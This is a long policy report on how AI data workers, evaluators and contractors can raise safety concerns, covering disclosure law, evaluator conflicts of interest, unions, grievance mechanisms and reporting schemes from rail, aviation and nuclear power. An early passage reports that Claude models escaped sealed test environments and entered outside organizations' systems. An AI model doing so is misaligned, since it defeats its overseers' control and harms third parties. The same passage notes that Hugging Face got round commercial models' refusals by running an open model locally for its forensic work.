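Laws that require companies to disclose intrusions mostly concern the data, not the model. Under EU law, for example, a company must normally notify a regulator within 72 hours of discovering a breach of personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Hugging Face was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customer or partner data. SB 53 requires the developer to report, so Hugging Face could have written to California's Office of Emergency Services only as a member of the public.

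Hugging Face also needed the technical means to work out what had happened. It used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines and told the commercial providers about the problem. A smaller company might have noticed the intrusion but been unable to show that AI agents were responsible.

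If Hugging Face's managers had decided to say nothing, an employee could have told a privacy regulator that customer data might be at risk. In the EU, the Whistleblowing Directive would have protected her, since it covers privacy. She would have had a harder time reporting only that an unknown model was behaving dangerously, because she couldn't have named the developer or the rule it had broken.

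Anthropic has disclosed that Claude models got out of test environments that were supposed to be sealed off and entered the systems of outside organizations, Tom's Guide reports. An outside firm that runs such a test may be the first to see that something has gone wrong, and may also have made the mistake that let it happen.

The firm and the developer then each have a reason to blame the other. Suppose their contract requires the firm to tell the developer about an incident within 24 hours and forbids it from telling anyone else. If the developer decides it has no duty to report, the organization whose systems the model entered may never find out. An engineer at the testing firm would know what happened, but to warn that organization she would have to break the contract and perhaps expose her employer's mistake.

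### Partners that also invest, resell or evaluate

A partner has less reason to report a fault if it profits from the model's success. Microsoft invests in OpenAI, resells its models and builds them into its own products. It also sat on the joint safety board, which reviewed models that Microsoft wanted to use. A long delay to GPT-4 would have held up Bing as well as OpenAI.

Accenture's position is more unusual, because it is supposed to evaluate Anthropic from the outside while the two companies also have a joint business group that helps large companies adopt Claude. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the evaluation. Anthropic pays for this work, whereas the nonprofits with which it has discussed pilots would use their own funding.

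Accenture's joint business could influence its evaluation even if nobody threatened the company. Suppose Accenture earned $20 million a year from the evaluation and $400 million from the joint business. If a harsh report raised the chance of losing the joint business by five percentage points, the expected loss would be $20 million, equal to the entire evaluation fee. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

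Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, accepts that independence matters. "Evaluators are only useful if people can trust what they report," he told Reuters in the story carried by The Indian Express. But this principle is not yet a safeguard, because Anthropic had said in September that the details of access and reporting were still being worked out. Warner's position also makes it hard to treat Faculty as separate from its parent, Accenture. When Accenture announced in January 2026 that it would buy Faculty, it said Warner would become Accenture's chief technology officer.

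Using a firm like Accenture is reasonable in some respects. It can supply many specialists, and because it has so many other clients, it could survive losing Anthropic more easily than a small evaluator could. There is also no evidence that its commercial ties have changed a finding. But financial auditors could have made the same argument about their size, and Congress still barred them from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit after Enron collapsed. No comparable rule exists for AI evaluators. The White House accord that leading AI executives signed in September 2026 calls for independent evaluation but does not explain how to conduct it.

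A Faculty employee in Britain who thinks a model endangers people's health or safety has more options than her American colleagues. She can report the danger to her employer, or to Anthropic if she reasonably believes Anthropic is mainly responsible for it. British law also protects reports that someone is deliberately concealing such a danger, so she could report it if Accenture suppressed a finding to protect the joint business.

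## Can unions and workers' associations carry safety concerns?

A union can pass on a safety concern without revealing which rater raised it, but unions of data workers have so far campaigned mainly over pay, health and job security. In the United States, labor law protects employees who complain together that their working conditions make a model unsafe, but probably not those who complain only about the model.

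### What changes when workers speak together

Suppose twelve raters tell their union that a chatbot recommends adult doses of medicine for small children. If one rater reported this alone, the vendor could use its task logs to identify them. The union can describe the fault without quoting any answer, so the vendor would have to suspect everyone who rates medical answers. A report without quotes would be harder for the developer to check, though the union could help by reproducing the fault in the public chatbot.

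Twelve reports also show that the fault recurs. A rater who keeps running out of time may think she is slow until she learns that many others have the same trouble. AWU-CWA and TechEquity pooled workers' experiences in a US survey and concluded that workers' lack of control over their work leads to "higher-risk AI systems". But they asked mainly about jobs, not about faults in particular models.

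A union also gives the rater representatives whom the vendor can't dismiss, so they can write to the developer or a legislator without risking their jobs. Union staff usually have no duty to act on a safety report, though, so a union is not a full reporting channel. Sharing project material with a union may also breach the rater's NDA. AWU-CWA and TechEquity want companies to let workers organize without fear of breaching NDAs.

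### How GlobalLogic's raters organized

Raters at Google's vendor GlobalLogic began forming private groups in late 2023, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that they contacted the Alphabet Workers Union the following February. Organizer Shannon Wait, the former data center worker whose reinstatement the union had won, took up their case.

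On 21 January 2025 Ricardo Levario and other union members used GlobalLogic's internal social channels to send all 1,800 raters a survey about pay and conditions. Two weeks later the company restricted the channels. Fraizer describes a ban on using them during working hours, but Eidelson reports that the union's complaint describes a ban on discussing wages in them.

That difference matters because an employer may be able to ban all socializing during working hours, but it generally can't forbid chat about pay while allowing chat about pets. A recording of a staff meeting supports the union's version. In it, a manager encouraged raters to share memes and jokes but said that pay and benefits weren't really appropriate to discuss with everyone.

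The day after the meeting, Levario filed his whistleblower complaint with GlobalLogic's parent, Hitachi. The timing suggests the complaint was about the restrictions, not the model. GlobalLogic's head of human resources replied at 8:59 a.m. on Monday, and Levario had lost his job by 1 p.m. He says the company told him he had violated the new policy.

Union membership then tripled, but GlobalLogic dismissed two more workers. Michael Bailey, another rater, said that his laid-off colleagues could have helped with his team's growing workload. At a disciplinary meeting, which he recorded with consent, a team leader warned him about trying to "rally the troops". He shared the recording in a private chat for union members, and GlobalLogic dismissed him after a leader got into the chat and saw it. The company dismissed the other worker after she warned colleagues that taking on management duties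 could affect their right to join the union.

GlobalLogic also told content moderators not to ask each other too many questions, while expecting them to be 97% accurate. Moderators who can't compare what they see are less likely to notice a recurring fault, so this rule could suppress safety concerns as well as organizing.

In April 2025 the workers published a letter demanding fairer pay and more job security. GlobalLogic had already laid off hundreds of people that year, and it had about 1,400 raters left by May. More than 200 contractors lost their jobs without warning in August, according to HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025). One of them, Andrew Lauzon, learned by email. When he asked why, the company cited a "ramp-down on the project".

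Workers alleged that the August layoffs were part of an effort to silence them. GlobalLogic declined to comment, and Google again said that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were the employers. Other explanations for the layoffs are plausible. GlobalLogic was hiring raters through subcontractors for $18 to $22 an hour, while those it had hired directly earned $28 to $32, and internal documents suggested that GlobalLogic was developing AI to do the rating.

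The number of union members among those who lost their jobs would be better evidence, but nobody has published it. Outlook Business puts total membership at about 60 in early 2024, though that date fits poorly with Fraizer's account of rapid growth a year later. If 60 of 1,400 raters were members, 200 people chosen at random would include about nine members, so a figure of 40 would be very suspicious.

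### The complaints to the labor board

The union has filed three charges with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB). The first, from February 2025, alleges retaliation and coercive rules, and was listed as open that December in the NLRB's *GlobalLogic and Hitachi, Joint Employers* (2025). The second, from March 2025, also names the staffing firm Digitive and adds an allegation of surveillance, which would fit Bailey's account of the chat. It was open in February 2026, according to the NLRB's *GlobalLogic and Digitive as Joint Employer/GlobalLogic and Hitachi as Joint Employer* (2025). The third, from May 2025, concerns a dismissal, and the NLRB still listed it as open in April 2026.

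An individual filed a fourth charge in December 2025, again alleging retaliation and coercive rules. NLRB's *Global Logic Inc* (2025) lists the case as open in late November 2026 and doesn't show whether this person was a rater. None of the four dockets shows a decision. Even if the workers win, the board can order reinstatement and back pay but not punitive damages, so a company may lose little by waiting.

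When Levario filed, the board lacked the quorum it needs to decide cases. It lost its quorum in January 2025, after President Trump dismissed one of its members, but had regained one by April 2026. Its regional offices could investigate charges in the meantime.

### What US labor law protects

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act, quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *NLRB v. Weingarten, Inc.* (1975), protects employees' "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they belong to a union. They must normally act together, but one person can speak for a group or try to organize one.

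The Act excludes independent contractors, so it doesn't cover most freelancers on platforms like Outlier. The board decides who is a contractor by weighing several factors rather than applying California's ABC test, so the same rater could be an employee under California law and a contractor under federal labor law. A rater in Nairobi has no rights under the Act. Employees of an evaluation organization usually have rights under the Act against their own employer, while a separate law covers testers employed by the federal government.

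Supervisors, who use their own judgment to discipline, assign or direct others, among other powers, are also excluded. GlobalLogic planned to have low-level leaders oversee performance reviews. That doesn't by itself make someone a supervisor, but it could if the leader's reviews determined people's pay, so the worker who warned colleagues about this was being reasonable. This matters for safety because an experienced team lead may be the person best placed to notice a pattern of dangerous answers.

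Employees can take a complaint outside their company. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Eastex, Inc. v. NLRB* (1978), a paper manufacturer had stopped its employees from distributing a union newsletter on its property. The newsletter criticized a "right-to-work" proposal and the president's veto of a higher minimum wage. The company argued that the law protected only action about conditions an employer could change. The appeals court rejected this argument, as FindLaw's summary notes, and the Supreme Court upheld its decision.

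A vendor often can't change a time limit that the developer has set. Under *Eastex*, raters can complain to the developer or to Congress instead. But the Court also said that some causes are too remote from employees' interests as employees for the Act to protect.

The other main limit comes from a 1953 Supreme Court decision about the Jefferson Standard Broadcasting Company. During a contract dispute, its technicians handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of the station's television programs but didn't mention the dispute. The Court upheld the technicians' dismissal because they had disparaged their employer's product without connecting the criticism to their working conditions.

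### Two complaints about the same model

Suppose five employees of a vendor write to a senator: "We get three minutes to check an answer about medicines. We can't do this properly, so the model's safety ratings are unreliable." The Act probably protects them, because they are acting together and the time limit is a working condition. It could also have protected Ed Stackhouse's similar letter about Bard.

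Raters could still lose that protection because of how they criticize the model. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled against sandwich shop workers who wanted paid sick leave. Their posters had suggested that customers might get sick from sandwiches made by sick staff. The court found the posters so disloyal that the employer could fire the workers, even though they were in a real labor dispute. Raters would be safer describing the time limit accurately than claiming that Gemini will kill the reader's child.

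Suppose the same five employees write only that the model recommends adult doses for children. They have enough time and training, and they are complaining that the developer won't fix the fault. This is a more direct safety warning, but the Act probably doesn't protect it. In 2004 the labor board ruled against two nursing home employees who had called a state hotline about excessive heat. It found that they were concerned about the residents, not their own working conditions.

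If the raters also lacked medical training, they could truthfully complain about that too, which would give them a better claim under labor law. But the developer might respond by hiring doctors as raters without fixing the model. If training isn't the problem, the raters have to rely on the whistleblower laws.

### Which company has to bargain

A union can win a longer time limit only from a company that controls the limit. In April 2026 the National Labor Relations Board ordered Google to bargain with the Alphabet Workers Union about the working conditions of writers, designers and other staff that the vendor Accenture Flex employs for Google's content work. *Accenture d/b/a Accenture Flex and Google, LLC, as joint employers* (2026) treats both companies as the workers' employers. The decision doesn't cover GlobalLogic's raters.

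Google told SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, that it did not object to the Accenture workers forming a union but was not their employer. It also told the board that it had stopped setting standards for their wages and benefits in July 2024. The board replied that Google should have raised this earlier. Alphabet Workers Union (2026) called Google's changes attempts to evade accountability, saying that Google still had full control over the work.

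Google said it would appeal, and the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Consolidation Order* (2026) assigned the case to the Ninth Circuit. Unions may find it harder to have a developer treated as a joint employer in future cases. According to LRI Online's *A Joint Employer Fight Will Head From The NLRB To Court*, the board has restored a standard that requires "substantial direct and immediate" control over core working conditions. A developer could try to avoid responsibility by leaving pay and benefits to the vendor while still writing the rating guidelines itself.

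Google escaped an earlier bargaining order over YouTube Music workers employed by the vendor Cognizant. Bloomberg Government's *Google Dodges Joint Employer Bargaining Order Via Court Test* reports that Google had hired the group in 2019 and let the contract end in 2024. Even when a company has to bargain, the duty covers only pay, hours and working conditions. That would normally include time limits and training, but not a decision to release a model.

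### What workers' organizations have asked for

In May 2023 more than 150 people who had worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted in Nairobi to form the African Content Moderators Union. That July, some of the workers who had labeled violent and abusive text for OpenAI through Sama petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate their working conditions. Their labels helped OpenAI build a safety filter, but the petition was about the harm the work had done to them. Most of the moderators' claims in the Kenyan courts are also about harm from the work.

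Kenyan data workers launched the Data Labelers Association in early 2025. It represents people who train AI systems, including freelancers who work on platforms. Its president, Joan Kinyua, told Arends that if she worked directly for Meta, she would be paid well and protected from the harm the work causes. She said that large technology companies follow labor law where governments take it seriously, but that in Kenya "there's nothing to follow".

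Moderators' unions from nine countries, including Kenya, formed a global alliance on 30 April 2025. No US union had joined at the time, according to Fraizer. The alliance could compare conditions at the same vendor in several countries, which would be useful when a developer moves work between countries.

| Organization | Main demands | Does any known demand concern model safety? |
|---|---|---|
| GlobalLogic raters in the Alphabet Workers Union | Fairer pay, job security | Not directly |
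| African Content Moderators Union | Better pay and mental health care | No |
| Data Labelers Association | Fair pay, protection from harmful work | No |
| Global alliance of moderators' unions | Living wages, secure jobs, mental health care | No, though lower quotas could improve accuracy |
| Google DeepMind staff in London (employees, for comparison) | An end to military uses, an ethics body, a right to refuse projects | Yes, mainly about how customers use the models |

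The DeepMind staff show that a union can make such demands. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reports that 98% of the votes cast by Communication Workers Union members there backed the campaign. The staff want an ethics body independent of management, and some have considered "research strikes", in which they would stop work that could significantly improve products such as Gemini. Steinhorn (2026) wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* on 1 December 2026 that a vote on union representation for about 1,200 staff was approaching.

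Raters would also benefit from a right to refuse work, such as prompts they lack the expertise to judge. But they have less bargaining power than DeepMind's researchers, who work directly for the developer and are much harder to replace.

### Too few members in too many places

A small union will miss many faults. In the earlier example of 1,000 raters, a rare fault reached about 49 of them. If 60 in every 1,400 raters belonged to the union, only about two of those 49 would be members. If one in five of the 49 recognized the fault, there would be roughly a 65% chance that none of those ten or so raters was a member. The union could catch more faults by also collecting reports from nonmembers.

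Wait estimated that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers at seven to ten contractors. Fraizer notes that workers at each contractor would probably have to bargain separately, and Google could still cancel the contract of any vendor whose workers won. Many raters also work from home and never meet. Freelancers may have no workplace to organize, and they can face legal risk under US antitrust law if they jointly refuse work below a certain price. A joint letter about dangerous answers would carry much less of that risk because it would not set a price.

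Unions also have to put their members' most urgent problems first. In July 2026, more than 4,500 Google workers signed a petition asking for guaranteed severance and voluntary buyouts before any mandatory layoffs, according to TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections*. A rater who could lose her job tomorrow has good reason to care more about severance than about a fault in Gemini.

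Raising safety concerns can conflict with protecting members' work. If a union reports that a model is too dangerous to keep training, the developer may pause the project and leave the union's members without tasks. The developer can also dismiss a warning as a bargaining tactic, especially during a pay dispute. To counter that, the union could have an independent expert check the fault before publicizing it, but the expert would need to see material that members' NDAs probably forbid them to share.

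## Can supply-chain grievance mechanisms handle AI safety reports?

A supply-chain grievance mechanism can handle a complaint from an annotator harmed by the work. It could also receive a warning that a model will harm other people, but to act on that warning it would need technical staff, much shorter deadlines and tight control of dangerous details. Other industries built these mechanisms because workers at a supplier often can't get an answer from the company at the top of the chain, and many raters have the same problem.

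### What the UN expects of companies

The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. They apply to companies of every size, but they aren't a treaty and nobody can sue under them. They matter mostly because governments have based laws on them.

Under Principle 22, a company that has caused or contributed to a harm should help put it right. If the harm is only "directly linked" to the company's products through a supplier, the United Nations commentary doesn't require the company to provide a remedy itself, though it should use any influence it has over the supplier. Suppose a vendor's annotators develop trauma symptoms. If the developer chose the violent material and set the quotas, it probably contributed to the harm. If it paid for counseling that the vendor never provided, it could argue that it was only linked to the harm.

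Under Principle 28, governments should make it easier to use complaint mechanisms that the state doesn't run. Companies should set up or join a mechanism for people they may harm (Principle 29), and industry initiatives should make sure one is available (Principle 30). Complainants don't have to allege a human rights abuse, and companies shouldn't use the mechanism to weaken unions or keep people out of court.

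Principle 31 gives eight criteria for an effective mechanism. They grew out of five pilot projects in 2009 and 2010, according to Shift's *Piloting Principles for Effective Company-Stakeholders Grievance Mechanisms*. In plain words, a mechanism should be:

- legitimate: its users trust it, and neither side can interfere with a case;
- accessible: people know about it, and language, cost or fear of reprisals doesn't keep them away;
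- predictable: the steps, rough deadlines and possible outcomes are public;
- equitable: complainants can get the information and advice they need to argue their case;
- transparent: complainants hear how their case is going, and the public can see how well the mechanism works;
- rights-compatible: outcomes respect human rights;
- a source of learning: the people running it look for patterns and try to prevent repeats;
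- based on dialogue: users have a say in its design, and the parties try to agree on a solution.

The last criterion applies only to mechanisms that companies help to run. If a case brought to such a mechanism needs a ruling, an independent third party should make it.

### The German act

Germany's supply-chain act applies to companies with at least 1,000 employees in the country. They must run a complaints procedure that covers human rights risks at their suppliers, protect complainants from punishment and keep their identities confidential. Complainants don't have to be victims. But the regulator, BAFA, has to act on a request only if the person making it credibly claims that the company's failings have violated their own rights or are about to.

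Amazon clearly has enough staff in Germany because of its warehouses, and Google and Microsoft probably do too. OpenAI and Anthropic probably don't.

The government has been weakening the act. In September 2025 the economics ministry told BAFA to pursue only "serious" violations, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Supply Chain Due Diligence Act (LkSG) is undergoing radical change* (2026). An opinion piece by a critic of the government, taz's *Aushöhlung des Lieferkettengesetzes* (August 2026), claimed that BAFA had only half its former staff. ZDFheute's *Lieferkettengesetz unter Druck* also reported that the ministry was systematically weakening BAFA's checks.

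A government bill to amend the German Supply Chain Act would end companies' annual reports under the act and reduce the grounds for fines. DIHK's *Changes to the German Supply Chain Act* explains that the basic duties would remain. Campaigners were still fighting the bill in June 2026. In July the governing coalition went further and agreed to limit the act to a few large companies. The headline of *Reformpaket der Koalition* (van Rinsum, 2026) calls this a "law for 150 companies". It is unclear whether either change has become law.

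The complaints procedures had problems even before these cuts. *Stellungnahme SV Pitz*, an expert statement to the German parliament, found "considerable deficits" in how the act worked for the people it should protect, and listed companies' internal complaints procedures first among them.

### The EU directive

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive will require the largest companies to find and address human rights harms in their own operations and supply chains. The original 2024 version covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover, according to DLA Piper's *Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive*. In February 2026, the EU raised these thresholds to more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion. Non-EU companies are covered if their turnover within the EU exceeds €1.5 billion, regardless of how many people they employ. Member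 states have until 26 July 2028 to pass the necessary laws and must apply them from 26 July 2029.

Silva expects the directive to cover the large technology companies, and Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all earn far more in the EU than the €1.5 billion threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic will be covered if their EU sales exceed it too. Mistral, as a French company, would also need more than 5,000 employees, so it will probably be exempt. Among the vendors, Accenture is legally Irish and easily large enough. Appen is too small, but its workers could still benefit because a covered client must also look into harm at its business partners.

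Under Article 14 of the directive, people who have suffered harm, or have reason to think they might, can file a complaint, as can their unions. Complainants can ask for follow-up, and the company must give reasons for its decision. Anyone else with information or concerns can submit a notification, anonymously or in confidence, but the company doesn't have to tell them what it did in response.

A notification about a dangerous model may still fall outside the directive, which mostly doesn't cover what customers do with a finished product. If a developer runs its own chatbot, harm from the chatbot might count as arising from the developer's "own operations", but no court can rule on that argument before 2029.

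Authorities will be able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The 2026 amendment removed an EU-wide rule on when victims can sue. This now depends on national law. The amendment also makes suspending a supplier a last resort. The company must first consider whether suspension would do more harm than staying, and must give reasonable notice. This could help a vendor's workers if a client wanted to leave over poor working conditions, but a client can still leave for commercial reasons, as Google did with Appen.

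### Complaints to National Contact Points

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has guidelines for multinational companies. Governments that accept them must set up a National Contact Point, an office that hears complaints about companies. A union or campaign group can complain on other people's behalf. The guidelines set no minimum company size, so they also apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and the vendors. If an American developer's vendor operates in a country without a contact point, such as Kenya, the complaint would normally go to the American one.

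The contact point offers mediation and can publish recommendations, but it can't fine companies or order them to do anything. A case often takes a year or more. No known case concerns the safety of an AI model.

### The Bangladesh accord

The best-known grievance mechanism that works across companies comes from the garment industry. After the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed in Bangladesh in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, clothing brands and unions signed a binding agreement on factory safety. It gave workers at the brands' suppliers a complaints mechanism that neither their employer nor any single brand controlled. The RSC, whose board includes brands, factory owners and unions, has run the mechanism since June 2020.

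Workers have filed more than 4,000 health and safety complaints, according to the International Accord's *Statement* (2025). They can file confidentially or anonymously. Outcomes have included reinstatement, maternity pay, sick leave and compensation for injuries and deaths. The International Accord, which represents the agreement's signatories, gives no figure for how many complaints succeeded.

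An older comparison better indicates how much workers trusted the accord. EU Reporter quotes Christie Miedema of the Clean Clothes Campaign as saying that the accord had received 1,329 complaints, while the government's mechanism reported 25 and had resolved 13 of them. The government's mechanism did not allow anonymous complaints. The gap is too large to dismiss, although Miedema's group supported the accord and the counts don't show how well either body handled complaints.

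The accord had two advantages over a hotline. Its mechanism worked alongside independent factory inspectors (International Labor Rights Forum, *Bangladesh*, 2019), so someone qualified could check a worker's claim. Brands also had to stop buying from factories that refused to make repairs. A supplier that ignored a complaint could therefore lose many customers at once.

Expanding the mechanism has been harder. The International Accord announced that the mechanism would also cover pay, contracts and severance from mid-November 2025, starting with more than 50 brands and 1,000 factories. *BGMEA concerned over Bangladesh RSC's labour rights expansion* (Singsit, 2025) reports that the factory owners' association raised concerns. By 4 February 2026 the expansion was on hold, and the RSC's board had approved a slower rollout starting with selected factories and brands.

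### What exists in data work

There is no known equivalent in AI data work. Vendors have their own hotlines, but no group of developers is known to have agreed to be bound by one. Amazon's screening of the labeling vendors it recommends covers cybersecurity and NDAs, according to Silva, but apparently not working conditions. Microsoft periodically reviews the vendors it lists, but its criteria are unclear. A cloud customer could therefore choose a recommended vendor whose workers have nowhere to complain.

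Microsoft's own assessment of its AI supply chain identified low wages, unpaid work and unsafe conditions, and Google has guidelines for buying data work ethically. Silva argues that outsiders cannot tell whether such measures work because the companies disclose so little about their vendors. She calls for accessible ways for workers to report abuses and get a remedy.

Workers also have to trust whoever receives a complaint. Grace, the laid-off Sama worker, told Arends that the company's counselors spent lunch with top management. Global Fairness Initiative's *GFI Report Exposes Systematic Labor Violations in Global Data Supply Chains* (2026) reports that East African data workers often lack the right to organize because companies misclassify them as contractors. In Bangladesh, by contrast, unions had helped negotiate the mechanism.

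### Two complaints from one project

Suppose Mary and Faith work for the same outsourcing firm in Nairobi. Mary labels descriptions of sexual violence so that a developer can build a filter. She has panic attacks and wants a lower quota and an independent counselor. Such harm is well documented. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* describes a former moderator who read up to 700 violent or sexually explicit texts a day and said he had lost his family because of the psychological toll.

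Faith is well, but she has found that the model gives working instructions for a toxic gas to anyone who claims to be a chemistry teacher.

| Criterion | Mary, harmed by the material | Faith, worried about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Independent of the vendor and the developer | Also independent of whoever decides on the release |
| Accessible | Open to her in her own language, despite her NDA | The same, even if she doesn't know whose model it is |
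| Predictable | Deadlines in weeks may be enough | Needs deadlines in hours or days |
| Equitable | Needs medical and legal advice | Needs advice on her NDA, but can't expect to see the developer's tests |
| Transparent | Can know everything about her case | Can learn that someone acted, but perhaps not how |
| Rights-compatible | Treatment, compensation or different work for her | Protection for people who aren't part of the case |
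| Source of learning | Shows whether colleagues are also ill | Shows whether the fault recurs |
| Based on dialogue | She can agree to a remedy | She can't agree to a risk on other people's behalf |

The Guiding Principles define a grievance as a "perceived injustice" that gives someone a sense of entitlement. Mary has a grievance, but Faith is a witness whom nobody has wronged. In a garment factory, the two roles usually overlap. A worker who reports a crack in a pillar is a witness, but she is also in danger because she works in the building.

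The developer is more clearly responsible in Faith's case, because it made the model itself, whereas it can blame the vendor for Mary's quota or lack of counseling. The Guiding Principles also tell companies to look for harm they might cause and to use outside information in doing so. Faith's report fits better as evidence for the developer's risk assessment than in a process for compensating victims.

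The dialogue criterion carries over worst. If Mary accepts a settlement, the mechanism can reasonably close her case. Faith's case should stay open until someone has checked the fault, because the model is just as dangerous as before if she settles or withdraws her report out of fear.

On the other hand, Faith can stay anonymous more easily. Someone has to know who Mary is to change her quota, whereas the developer can fix the model without learning Faith's name. The vendor might still identify her from its task logs. If it then dismissed her, she would have a grievance of her own, and a mechanism like the one in Bangladesh could try to get her reinstated.

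### What Faith's report would need

**Technical triage** means deciding quickly which reports are serious. A labor specialist can assess Mary's complaint, but assessing Faith's requires someone who can run the same prompt on the right version of the model and a chemist who can judge the answer. The developer has the model, so an independent mechanism would need a right to access it, similar to the accord inspectors' right to enter factories.

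It would also need enough staff. In the earlier example of 1,000 raters, a rare fault produced up to 50 real reports and about 500 false alarms. At 20 minutes each, one person would need about 183 hours to check them all, or more than four and a half working weeks. Grouping similar reports would save much of that time.

**Speed** matters because a developer could release the model while the case is pending. An engineer who sees a cracked pillar can evacuate the building before anyone knows the cause. The equivalent for Faith's report would be a first check within a day or two and a temporary block on the dangerous answers while specialists investigate. A false alarm would then do the developer little harm. Delaying a whole release would do far more, so the mechanism should require stronger evidence before requesting a delay.

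**Control of hazardous information** conflicts with the usual advice on transparency, such as the UN commentary's suggestion to publish statistics and case studies to build trust. The RSC could safely announce that a factory had a cracked pillar, but publishing Faith's prompt could help someone make the gas. She should be able to describe the problem in general terms first, then send the prompt through a secure route that only a few specialists can open. Her union representative could support her without seeing the prompt, and the vendor doesn't need a copy.

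The mechanism could still publish how many reports it received, how quickly it checked them and how many led to a fix. It should be careful about publishing the details of a report even after the developer has fixed its model, because the same prompt may work on a competitor's.

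## How could a reporting route include people outside the payroll?

A reporting route can include people outside the payroll if it accepts reports from anyone who does the work, and if neither their employer nor the employer's client runs it. British railways and American aviation have such routes, and US nuclear regulations forbid contractors to retaliate against workers who report concerns. For AI, there are draft laws, usable contract terms and a few advice services, but nobody is known to have combined them into a route that a data annotator could use.

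### CIRAS and the British rail supply chain

The Confidential Incident Reporting and Analysis Service (CIRAS) has taken safety concerns from British railway workers since 1996, and it now also covers buses, trams and suppliers. It belongs to the Rail Safety and Standards Board, an industry body. Workers can report by phone, online form or app. They can report any company, not just their employer, and CIRAS doesn't expect them to try their manager first. A track worker employed by a subcontractor can therefore report a fault at the company that owns the site, much as a rater employed by a vendor might want to report an AI developer.

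According to CIRAS's *Report safety concerns confidentially*, workers can use the service if their employer is a member, so people at the bottom of the contracting chain may have no access if their firm hasn't joined.

CIRAS explains that only a three-person team knows who made a report. The team leaves out job titles and mentions a location only if enough people work there. If the worker has already complained elsewhere, the team asks how she worded that complaint and words the new report differently. It forwards screenshots of her photos instead of the originals, under file names the company can't trace. After closing the report, it destroys her details.

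The team needs those details until then because it passes the company's reply to her. If she is still worried, it relays a further exchange between her and the company, according to CIRAS's *Speak up safely*. CIRAS can insist on a reply but can't force the company to act. It turns away reports of dangers that need immediate attention, because protecting a reporter's identity takes time. It publishes lessons in newsletters, but only members can read all the reports.

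CIRAS is a small service that handled 250 reports in the year to April 2020, according to its *Here's what people told us about in 2019/2020*. It had received more than 2,500 in roughly its first three years as a national scheme, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Confidential Incident Reporting and Analysis System for the UK Rail Industry*. The drop could mean that companies' own channels have improved, or that fewer workers know about CIRAS.

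Evidence of CIRAS's effect is mostly indirect. *Mitigating safety risk through confidential reporting* (Langer, Miles and Morris, 2017) argues that CIRAS has clearly made the railway safer but concedes that nobody can be certain how many accidents it has prevented. In CIRAS's *Our members survey*, conducted in late 2025, 79% of member companies' representatives said it helped bring out concerns they might otherwise miss. These are the views of the companies, not the workers. Nearly all the representatives (99%) also thought their company dealt well with concerns, though 62% recognized that staff might see it differently.

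### NASA's reports from anyone in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, D.C., after its crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts. Raters at two vendors who see the same fault in a model are in a similar position.

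The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in April 1976, accepts reports from any interested person, whoever employs them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, pays for the system, but the space agency NASA runs it. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA had recognized that people wouldn't trust a program run by the body that could penalize them.

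The FAA also gives people a reason to report their own mistakes. It can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't fine her or suspend her license if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years;
- she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when she should have known about it.

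This immunity would do little for a rater, who usually hasn't broken a safety rule. She fears losing her work, and the FAA's promise doesn't cover that.

Two analysts screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. They combine reports about the same event and sometimes phone the reporter. NASA then returns the strip of the form with the reporter's name on it, as proof of reporting, and destroys the original report. It sends urgent findings to whoever can fix the problem, and it publishes reports with names removed in a searchable database and a monthly newsletter.

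By April 2026 NASA's aviation reporting system had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts. The system is open to everyone, but it doesn't reach all groups equally. In February 2026 pilots sent about 69% of the reports and mechanics about 3%.

NASA says the system contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans nonessential talk during critical parts of a flight. In a smaller case, an airport in Los Angeles agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" after an alert about confusing markings. NASA admits that no one can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

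NASA runs a similar system for US railroads. Derailments fell at three of the sites that tried it, though other changes there may have contributed. The GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that some lessons from the system never reached the wider industry.

### Contractors at nuclear plants

A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule (10 CFR 50.7) bars a plant's operator, contractors and subcontractors from punishing an employee for raising a safety concern with the commission or her employer. It also bars agreements that would discourage her from doing so. It doesn't promise her confidentiality. She has 180 days to file a retaliation complaint with the Labor Department, which can order her reinstatement and back pay.

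A worker can take a safety concern directly to the commission, which normally withholds her name from the plant. The commission either inspects the problem itself or asks the operator to investigate, then tells her the result. If she complains of retaliation, her name has to be disclosed because nobody can investigate the complaint without it. The commission publishes figures on the allegations it receives, but these are a poor measure of the rule's effect, since a rise could mean more danger or more trust.

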